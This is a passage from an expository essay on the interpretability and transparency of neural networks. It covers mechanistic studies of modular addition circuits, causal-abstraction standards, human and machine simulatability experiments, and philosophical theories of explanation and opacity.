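Removing what the explanation left out improved the network, while removing what it included made the network do worse than guessing. The team also measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how much worse it did without them. These measurements showed that the circuit had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, which could not be seen from the network's accuracy. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

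*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work to networks that learn other group operations and called the algorithm "completely understandable". Later researchers have been less satisfied with parts of the account.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm. They fixed the attention weights, which made it harder for the network to multiply. Their network also placed the numbers on circles, but it then took the point halfway between $a$ and $b$. The direction of this midpoint indicates the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the score for each answer becomes

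$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The network compensated by using several circles. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza algorithm and the earlier one the clock algorithm. They thought networks like Nanda's still used the clock algorithm.

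Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that the original account described what entered and left the feed-forward layer, but not how the layer got from one to the other. They supplied the missing step for pizza networks. Each neuron calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

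The right side is two thirds of the clock algorithm's score. The researchers used this to bound the layer's error without running it on every input, which is good evidence that they had understood the layer rather than just recorded its behaviour.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then questioned the distinction between clocks and pizzas as well, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the models that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the inputs to the neurons formed the same flat disc in the clock network as in the pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They also reported a correction to Nanda and colleagues, who had described neurons in the first layer with products of waves. According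 to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), these neurons add a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$. Both Zhong's models and the new ones used remainders after division by 59, so the result applies to the original network only if that network works the same way.

An explanation can pass many tests and still need this much revision if the tests cover only part of it. Nanda and colleagues' ablations mostly tested the frequencies and the final scores, and those findings have lasted. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still treats the circle as a robust regularity across studies. The account of how the network combines $a$ and $b$ relied more on how well formulas fitted the activations. Replacing a neuron's activation with a formula that gives nearly the same number cannot show how the network computed that number.

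A good fit can also be poor evidence for one algorithm over another. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial data from the clock and pizza algorithms and found that each algorithm's formulas explained 81% of the variation in the other's data.

### What a tested explanation claims

Even if an algorithm matches a network under every intervention that researchers tried, someone could ask whether the network really carries out the algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) answer that matching under interventions is what carrying out an algorithm means. They argue that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, after a suitable choice of variables. They draw on the view, associated with the philosopher James Woodward, that explaining something means saying how it would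 have differed under other conditions.

Much then depends on which choices of variables are suitable. A rotation seems harmless, but proofs show that almost any algorithm for the task can pass if any alignment map is allowed, however contrived. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence of their definition, but they think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do on untried inputs.

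They illustrate this with a task in which a child sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One possible method is to check the first pair, check the second, and compare the results. A child who does this should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided that the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was too general. In a network that had learned such a task, researchers found this three-step algorithm only after rotating the activations. Predictions like the one about arrows are a good reason to care whether the algorithm is really there, since a list of the network's past answers would not provide them.

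Joshi and colleagues share the causal standard but think researchers often claim more than their experiments support. They want every claim to name the quantity it is about (the estimand), the class of interventions it covers, and the rival explanations the evidence cannot rule out. For example, if a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that these changes affect refusal on the prompts tested. Neither finding shows that the layer contains the refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new ways of tricking the model.

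In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supports. The figure depends on how people read verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so it measures unclear wording more than false results.

Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable at present is harder to accept. These are claims about what a model would have done with a particular prompt if something inside it had been different. If the claim concerns specified activations, a researcher can test it by changing those activations and running the same prompt again. Claims about concepts are difficult to test. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher would need to know how to change that recognition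 and nothing else.

For the network that adds three numbers, a claim that meets their demands might be: "Replacing this unit's value with its value from another input changes the output as the two-step algorithm predicts for 90% of input pairs, with digits from 0 to 9." This is clumsier than "the network adds the first two numbers first", but a reader can tell which experiment would refute it.

### Untested inputs and other tasks

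With digits from 0 to 9, the adding network has only 1,000 possible inputs, and a computer could easily test all million ordered pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues could also run their network on every pair of numbers. Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so any test covers only a sample, and different explanations may fit that sample equally well. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Drori's sentences that paired a man with a woman had this problem.

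The choice of interventions matters too. Suppose two components each supply the same value and the network needs only one of them. Ablating either alone would change nothing, so a researcher who never ablated both together would conclude that neither mattered.

A further limit is that an explanation may cover only one of a network's behaviors. The modular addition network does only one thing, so explaining how it adds comes close to explaining the whole network. But a language model uses the same components for many tasks, so even a perfect explanation of how it closes quotation marks would not explain how it answers a medical question.

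Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took much manual work and that larger models would need better automated methods. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, became more pessimistic, writing in a later comment under the post that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model and doubting that anyone would. Shlegeris now thinks researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had been useful on small models, and that the explanation of modular addition had held up "quite well" under a version of the test.

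## The view that a person must be able to work through the model

People who want a model to be simulatable think it is transparent only if somebody can understand it. An explanation can pass every intervention test and still be useless to the person who needs it. Suppose an algorithm with ten thousand variables matches a network under every exchange of activations that researchers try. The algorithm explains the network by the causal standard, but nobody could follow it from beginning to end.

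The case for this standard is practical. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, describe a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a machine learning model. The lawyer may want to check the calculation and argue about how much the score would change if a small fact about the client were different. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, add that an expert who can follow a model can combine its logic with their own knowledge and notice when it relies on something irrelevant. Downloading the weights or reading a derivation of the architecture would not help the lawyer much.

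### Calculating, predicting and predicting changes

Working through a model can mean three things. For the unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and constant 0.3, which turned the inputs 2 and 1 into 0.3, a person can do the arithmetic, 1 − 1 + 0.3. Someone who has watched the unit for a while may be able to predict its output without calculating, having noticed that it is always zero when the second input is much larger than the first. Or a person may be able to predict the effect of a change, for instance that raising the second input from 1 to 2 lowers the output to zero.

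Lipton's strict definition demands the arithmetic, but most experiments test prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the usual names: forward simulation is predicting the output for an input, and counterfactual simulation is predicting what the model will do after someone alters an input whose output is already known. In both cases researchers usually measure how much an explanation helps:

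$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Suppose people try to predict which loan applications a model will approve. After seeing some of its past decisions, they get 62 out of 100 right, and after also seeing explanations of those decisions, they get 70 right, a gain of 8 percentage points. The 70% means little by itself, because if the model approves 70% of applications, anyone who always answers "approve" will also get 70% right.

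Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, addressed two other causes of misleadingly good results. An explanation of the case people have to predict may reveal the model's answer, so their forward test explained some cases and asked about others. Also, because most models are usually right, people can predict them well by working out the right answer themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that the model got half of them wrong.

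### Arithmetic by hand

A language model with 8 billion parameters, such as Steerling-8B, needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 250 years to produce one token. A thousand people could finish in three months by sharing the work, but none of them would have followed the whole calculation. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human ability keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. Even if a month counted as reasonable, one person would need about 3,000 times that long.

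People can do the arithmetic for very small networks, though less reliably than one might expect. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them three models that answered yes or no: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a neural network with three hidden units. For the regression and the network, a worksheet led participants through every multiplication and addition. Participants then had to give the model's answer for the same input with one number slightly changed. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Someone guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

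| Model | Original input, % correct | Changed input, % correct | Both, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| Neural network | 60 | 54 | 36 |

For the changed input, participants' answers about the network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even among those who ran the network correctly on the original input, only 61% answered correctly for the changed one, compared with 83% for the tree. A person can apparently carry out every step of a model's calculation and still have little idea of how the model behaves. Some participants spent more than half an hour on the network, although it needed fewer than thirty multiplications.

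Another experiment suggests why networks are so hard to follow. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) asked 334 people multiple-choice questions about what various formulas would do. They then fitted a model to predict a score out of 100 that combines how often people were right with how confident they were. Each extra component of a formula lowers the predicted score by 0.2 points, and each operation lowers it by another 0.5. An operation other than basic arithmetic, such as a cosine or a square root, lowers it by a further 3.4, and applying such operations one after another lowers it by 4.5 more each time. The model explains only about half of the variation in the answers, but it suggests that nesting functions makes a formula much harder to follow than lengthening it does. A neural network also consists of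 nested functions, although replacing negative numbers with zero is easier than taking a cosine.

Lage and colleagues gave people sets of rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Adding intermediate concepts made the rules harder to use than adding more rules did. This is a difficulty for designs like the concept bottleneck, because each named concept is one more thing for a reader to keep in mind.

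Researchers often skip such tests and call a model simulatable because of its type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen methods on 216 datasets and classifies decision trees and learned formulas as simulatable. It uses structural measures such as tree size instead of human judgments, which would have been hard to collect consistently at that scale. This is reasonable for comparing accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a person could work through a particular tree or formula.

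### The apartment experiments

Many people expect that someone who can simulate a model will also use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features of the apartment or all eight, and it was either clear, with its weights on display, or a black box. The clear two-feature model was, in thousands of dollars,

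$$\text{price} = 350 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1 \times \text{square feet} - 260$$

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Ten of the test apartments were ordinary. The last was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, which is much too high because it doesn't account for the odd layout. Participants who used the model well would stay close to its predictions for the ordinary apartments and depart from its prediction for this one.

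The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants varied. The figures are approximate and derived from the published test statistics. The column on guessing compares the clear two-feature model with the average of the other three presentations, and the column on ordinary apartments compares that model with the eight-feature black box. The last column compares clear models with black boxes.

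| Experiment | People | Better at guessing the model's prediction | Difference in following the model, ordinary apartments | Followed the bad prediction more closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.88 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | 0.98 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate before meeting the model | 1,000 | not measured | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
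| 4. No guessing, no warning | 397 | not measured | not measured | 0.37 |
| 4. No guessing, warning about odd layout | 403 | not measured | not measured | 0.00 (not significant) |

The clear two-feature model was much easier for people to simulate, as the researchers had predicted. But people did not follow it any more closely when it was right, although they would have done better to copy its predictions. When a model was badly wrong, people were less likely to correct it if it was clear. This effect was smaller than the advantage in simulation, but it appeared in three of the four experiments. In the first experiment, people also reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not act on it.

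Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, since people who are busy looking at weights may not notice that the apartment is peculiar. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. People with the clear two-feature model had guessed its high prediction fairly well, so they had a high number in front of them. People with a black box tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

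In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared, which fits both explanations. The fourth experiment removed the guessing and the harm came back, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole cause. The harm disappeared again when a message drew attention to the layout, which the researchers take as support for overload. But this experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights and a constant are not an overwhelming amount of information. People may also have found the price more convincing because they could see how it added up, and the message would help with that too.

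The participants were laypeople using one simple formula, and doctors or data scientists might do better. Seeing the model's weights made participants more likely to accept its mistake, but the weights also helped the researchers find it. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing that the model valued each bathroom at $350,000, and they point out that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.

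### Explanations of neural networks

People cannot run most networks by hand, so researchers test whether explanations help people predict a network's outputs. Hase and Bansal trained neural networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics.

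Without explanations, the students predicted the network's output correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the network's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, plus or minus 9. A network that compared inputs with prototypes, much as ProtoPNet does, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 10 points, with a similar margin of error. But these were the only two clear results in twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, and Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings were associated with better predictions.

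An explanation can fail when the input changes. In one example, a network classified a review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive, and an explanation gave that word as the condition for the answer. When the review was altered, with "teary" replacing "bittersweet" among other changes, the network's answer flipped. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the altered review.

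Language models' explanations of their own answers have not helped people much more. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked how GPT-4 would answer a related question. If the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the follow-up might be about a sports car. Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that such explanations can help, particularly when they state a criterion that also applies to the follow-up. The gain in accuracy is small and, with so few participants, uncertain. The much larger rise in confidence is worrying because people who feel they understand a model may check it less.

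### Letting a machine do the reading

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and a large network has too many parts for people to read one by one. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model write an explanation of what made a neuron activate, and had a language model predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. They scored the explanation by how good the predictions were. *ConSim* (2025) uses a similar idea for whole classifiers. A language model reads a description of the task and sometimes an explanation of the classifier, studies examples of its decisions, and then predicts its decisions on new inputs.

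Predictions by machine readers can reasonably count as evidence. If a reader, human or machine, predicts a network's behavior better with an explanation than without it, the explanation has probably given the reader some information about the network. Machine readers also let researchers test thousands of explanations under the same conditions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends substituting machines for people by citing earlier work in which machine scores correlated positively with people's judgments of how useful explanations were.

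Hong and Roth's results give less reason for confidence. They had language models make the same kind of predictions as their human participants. Averaged across models and question types, explanations improved a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as a person only about 60% of the time.

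A machine reader can also succeed without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the ConSim experiments with new models and datasets. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's decisions, readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score that high, the readers must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes themselves, presumably because the same texts misled both.

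Explanations added little to this. One method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712 on the group of professions that included dentists.

ConSim replaces class names with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent this shortcut, so that the reader has to learn from the explanation. Poché and colleagues also tested an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for. It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They tested only readers with up to 15 billion parameters, and more capable ones might make better use of explanations. But more capable readers can also solve more tasks without an explanation, so testing them requires stricter controls.

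Even if a machine reader passed these controls, it might not help a person understand the network. The most accurate reader would be an exact copy of the network, which would predict every output and explain nothing. The reader in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is fairly close to such a copy, since it has the same architecture as the model it predicts. People who know only that the reader's predictions are usually right have exchanged one black box for another. A machine's success can be evidence that an explanation contains information about a network, but only experiments on people can show whether a person can use that information.

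### Predicting without understanding

People can often predict a system from its behaviour alone. Anyone who can multiply can predict a pocket calculator's answer to 7 × 8 without knowing anything about its circuits. In Hong and Roth's experiment, when the follow-up changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", people predicted GPT-4 correctly 82% of the time before seeing any explanation. People can also understand a system without being able to predict it. A programmer may understand every line of a short program that calculates the digits of pi and still not know the millionth digit.

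Subtracting the accuracy people reach without an explanation removes what they could have predicted anyway. The gain still doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because even random highlighting can be helpful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. The gain also depends on which inputs the researchers choose. It ranged from −2 to 6 percentage points across Hong and Roth's seven ways of writing follow-up questions.

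The most informative inputs are those on which a model does something people would not expect from its usual behaviour. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's mistakes and using tasks that readers cannot easily solve themselves. The three-bathroom apartment was a test of this kind. People who had seen only the black box's past predictions expected it to account sensibly for the layout, whereas anyone who knew the formula could work out that it would add $350,000 for each bathroom.

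## The view that a network is transparent only to someone, for some purpose

Seeing the apartment formula helped the researchers find the model's weakness but made participants more inclined to accept a bad prediction. It is hard to say whether such a model is transparent without specifying to whom and for what purpose. Several philosophers think the same is true of every network, because different people need to know different things about it. In their view, no single standard determines who may call a network transparent.

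This view grew out of an older debate about what it takes to explain anything. Four of the five standards each resemble a theory from that debate, though none matches exactly.

### Theories of explanation

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the position of Mars. An astronomer can deduce where Mars will be at a future time from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. Hempel thought such a deduction gives understanding because it shows the event was to be expected. A coincidence cannot take the place of the law, so the fact that every member of a school board happens to be bald does not explain why one of them is.

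The best-known difficulty is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. Suppose that the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 20 metres long, and this seems to explain its length. Someone could just as validly deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but that wouldn't explain the height, because the shadow isn't the reason the pole is that high.

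In a network, too, we can deduce a value from something that is not the reason for it. If a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and constant 0.3, anyone can deduce from the inputs 2 and 1 that its output is 0.3. They can also deduce that the first input was 2 from the output, the weights, the constant and the second input, but the output is not the reason for the input.

The standard of derived design relies on Hempel's idea, since a derivation like CRATE's is meant to show that layers of a certain form were to be expected. However, the derivation's main premise is a goal the designers chose, not a law of nature, as Hempel required. Its conclusion is also about the form of the layers, so it cannot explain a particular output of the trained network.

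Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that biologists mostly explain things by describing mechanisms. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end. To explain how a cell makes a protein, a biologist describes how messenger RNA binds to a ribosome, how the ribosome moves along it, and how the finished protein comes off. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, add that such an explanation should have no gaps. It is difficult to know at what level of detail to stop. One explanation may treat a neuron's firing as a single activity, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane.

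The standard of readable parts comes closest to this theory, but naming the parts is not enough to describe a mechanism. Steerling-8B's named concepts show what raised the score for a word, but not how the earlier layers determine which concepts are active.

On James Woodward's theory, which the causal standard relies on, the flagpole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round. This is because sawing a metre off the pole would shorten the shadow by two metres, while sloping the ground away from the pole would lengthen the shadow without changing the pole.

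Back-up causes are harder for this theory. In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, someone's knee hits a desk and tips over an inkwell. If a cat was about to knock the inkwell over anyway, the knee still caused the spill, even though the ink would have spilled either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* therefore restricts a simple version of Woodward's condition to cases with no potential back-up causes. Networks often have back-ups too. Researchers who study a network must also first decide which combinations of activations to treat as variables, a step the flagpole does not require because everyone knows what a pole's height is.

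In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated explanations as answers to why-questions, which are incomplete until someone specifies a contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, why he ate an apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. Similarly, someone who asks why a bank's network refused a loan may want to know why it refused this applicant but accepted a neighbour with the same income, or why it refused the loan instead of offering a smaller one.

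Van Fraassen also let the context determine what counts as a relevant answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that, without further limits, this would allow almost anything to explain anything. If people in some context considered the influence of the stars relevant, the stars could explain the date of President Kennedy's death. Unlike the five standards, the view that transparency is relative to a person and a purpose rests on van Fraassen's theory, so the objection applies to it too.

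Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) shifted attention from explanations to the people who use them. They held that scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory that is intelligible to them, and that a theory is intelligible to them if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure rises.

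Lipton's simulatability also concerns an ability, but in its strict form it requires people to carry out every calculation in a model, whereas de Regt and Dieks are interested in what people can foresee without calculating. Slack and colleagues' results show how different these abilities are, since their participants worked through a small network correctly but could hardly predict how a change would affect it.

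It is also uncertain whether scientists must understand a model to learn from it. Beisbart and Räz report Emily Sullivan's argument that they need not. A scientist can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing how it does so. In Sullivan's view, the understanding people can get from a network trained to recognise melanoma is limited more by a lack of evidence about how the model relates to melanoma itself than by their ignorance of its inner workings.

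Open access, the remaining standard, has no theory of explanation behind it.

### What different people need to know

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulations, said in 2009 that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". By this definition, no system is opaque in itself. But Humphreys said little about which elements are relevant.

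On this view, a network is transparent to a person who knows its relevant elements. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, proposes that these are the elements a person can cite to explain a step in the process or its output, and that they vary with the person's role. With a bank's system for estimating loan risk, for example, a teller who enters applications has to know what kind of value goes in each field and which output to pass on. An engineer who wants to improve the system has to find variables inside it and change them. The applicant, the employee who makes the final decision and the regulator who checks for discrimination all need to know other things.

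Zednik sorts these needs using a scheme borrowed from David Marr, who studied vision. People can ask what a system does, why it does that, how it does it, and where in the machine it happens. A list of trained weights may help an engineer who asks how, but it would be of little use to a refused applicant who asks why. Zednik considers the different kinds of explanation equally legitimate, much as a person's behaviour can be explained by neurons or by beliefs and desires.

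Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, keeps the audience fixed and varies the task. Creel considers only skilled users and creators, and distinguishes three things that they may know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
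- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data.

People can understand a system's algorithm, its code, or a particular run without understanding the others. For instance, cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model with two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that the field had not noticed. They had known the algorithm, but not everything about how the code carried it out. When cosmic rays corrupt the data of a balloon-borne telescope, even perfect knowledge of the algorithm and the code will not reveal the fault. Someone with a network's weights can trace every neuron's response to a photograph and still not know the general rule the network uses to classify photographs.

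The task determines which kind of knowledge is worth seeking. Google researchers generated pictures that an image network would classify as dumbbells, to find out what it had learned about them. Many of the pictures included a forearm or biceps lifting the weight. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed something about the training photographs, in which dumbbells mostly appeared with arms. The researchers considered the arms a fault, but Creel points out that this judgement depended on their own idea of a dumbbell. Arms might help a program find photographs of gyms but mislead a robot that tidies gyms.

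Creel is more accepting than Rudin of approximations such as LIME's weighted sums. Applied to a diagnostic system, LIME might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as counting towards flu. Creel calls this a form of functional transparency, while acknowledging that the original system never builds such a sum. The list could help a doctor notice an absurd correlation, such as toe injuries counting towards short-sightedness. But Rudin's objection still applies, since the approximation may be wrong about some patients. The same doctor would need something else to check how the system actually reaches its diagnoses.

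### Doing without transparency

If the purpose determines what people need to know, they might be able to pursue that purpose directly, without considering transparency. Maya Krishnan argued for this in 2020. According to Beisbart and Räz, Krishnan lists several aims that interpretability serves, including justifying a model's use, dealing with discrimination and combining the model with human judgement. Since people can describe these aims without mentioning interpretability, Krishnan concludes that they should also pursue them without reference to it. For example, an auditor could test whether a loan network treats women worse than men by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

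Beisbart and Räz reply that understanding may be valuable for its own sake, and that it may be useful for many purposes at once, as money is. The second reply is more convincing. Comparing pairs of applications tests for a problem the auditor has already thought of, whereas someone who understands the network may notice a problem nobody was looking for. But Krishnan is right that a company whose only aim is to avoid discrimination should report how its network treats different groups, rather than just call the network transparent.

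Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) similarly separated trust from transparency. They argued that people can be justified in trusting a computer simulation they cannot follow if the process that produces its results is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known solutions, past success and expert judgement. Durán and others have since applied the idea to medical AI. The idea is appealing because people already trust many things they do not understand.

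A network's good record is evidence only of how it will perform under similar conditions. Rudin's x-ray network, which relied on the word "portable", might do well in the hospital where it was trained and badly in one that used portable machines for everybody. Even if a network is reliable, that doesn't justify calling it transparent, though it may be a good reason to use a black box.

Erasmus and colleagues argue, by contrast, that networks are already explainable, however complex they are. Suppose an event follows from a single law. Replacing that law with a hundred narrower laws that together imply it makes the deduction harder to follow, but it is still a deduction and therefore still an explanation in Hempel's sense. They argue the same about mechanistic explanations. On this account, complexity reduces understanding, and people should ask for interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues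 define as turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand.

Beisbart and Räz find these definitions artificial because researchers who try to make networks explainable do not usually start with an explanation that only needs simplifying. Another reason for doubt is the flagpole example, which shows that a valid deduction may explain nothing. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that Woodward's theory may help with such problems. They set it aside because it requires deeper or more satisfying explanations, a requirement they think has no bearing on whether something is explainable at all.

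Calling a network explainable does not help a buyer if every network is explainable. But Erasmus and colleagues are right that a correct account of a network remains correct even when it is too long for a person to follow, because its truth, unlike its usability, does not depend on the reader.

### Which properties make networks opaque?

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) examines what makes networks opaque. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. Researchers have blamed five properties of networks for one or both kinds of opacity.

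Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that people generally consider transparent, such as a small decision tree or naive Bayes classifier (which weighs each feature separately and combines the results). If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity.

| Property | Enough to make inference opaque? | Enough to make training opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| Very many parameters | Yes | No |
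| Continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinear functions | No | No |
| Internal variables with no fixed meaning | No | No |
| Training on small batches, one after another | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

A short chain of nonlinear functions is easy enough to follow, although nonlinearity is often blamed for making networks opaque. In one of Søgaard's examples, the first function turns $x$ into $3x + 4$ if $x$ is above 30 and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If the result is above 15, the second function multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. A starting value of 40 therefore becomes 124 and then 499, and anyone can work out what happens in each range of values. A chain becomes hard to follow only when it is long.

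The order of the training examples cannot make a network's inference opaque, because the same weights could in principle arise by chance. If one network learned its weights from a million examples and a random number generator produced identical weights for another, the two would be equally easy or hard to understand. But to explain how the first network got its weights, researchers would need a record of its training examples and their order.

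Søgaard proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study struggled with a network that had only three hidden units, which suggests that the same network can be opaque to one group and transparent to another. This does not refute the hypothesis, because the definition of inference-opacity concerns experts and the participants were laypeople.

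The conclusion about variables without a fixed meaning is less secure. Søgaard compares them to mass, which combines density and volume and which people understand without difficulty. But mass has a name and a long history of use. Suppose a unit adds half of a person's age to a third of their house number. Experts could calculate its output for anybody and predict the effect of any change, yet they might have no idea why the quantity should matter. Whether they can "say why" the network gives an answer depends on what they wanted to know.

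Søgaard also compares networks with human decision-makers, such as a doctor whose previous patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. If a new patient suspects that their eyebrows influenced the diagnosis, nobody can check, and the doctor may not know. With a network, people can at least study every step of the calculation.

### Criteria for a good explanation

Recent philosophical work on mechanistic interpretability accepts that purposes matter but tries to limit what they can justify. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different aims. Someone who wants to control a network's outputs may therefore divide it into different parts than someone who wants to detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge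 each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so a division that supports none of these would fail for any purpose.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets stricter conditions for a valid explanation. It must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, describe an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could prove false. The steps of the explanation should also match the network's intermediate activations, since producing the same outputs is not enough.

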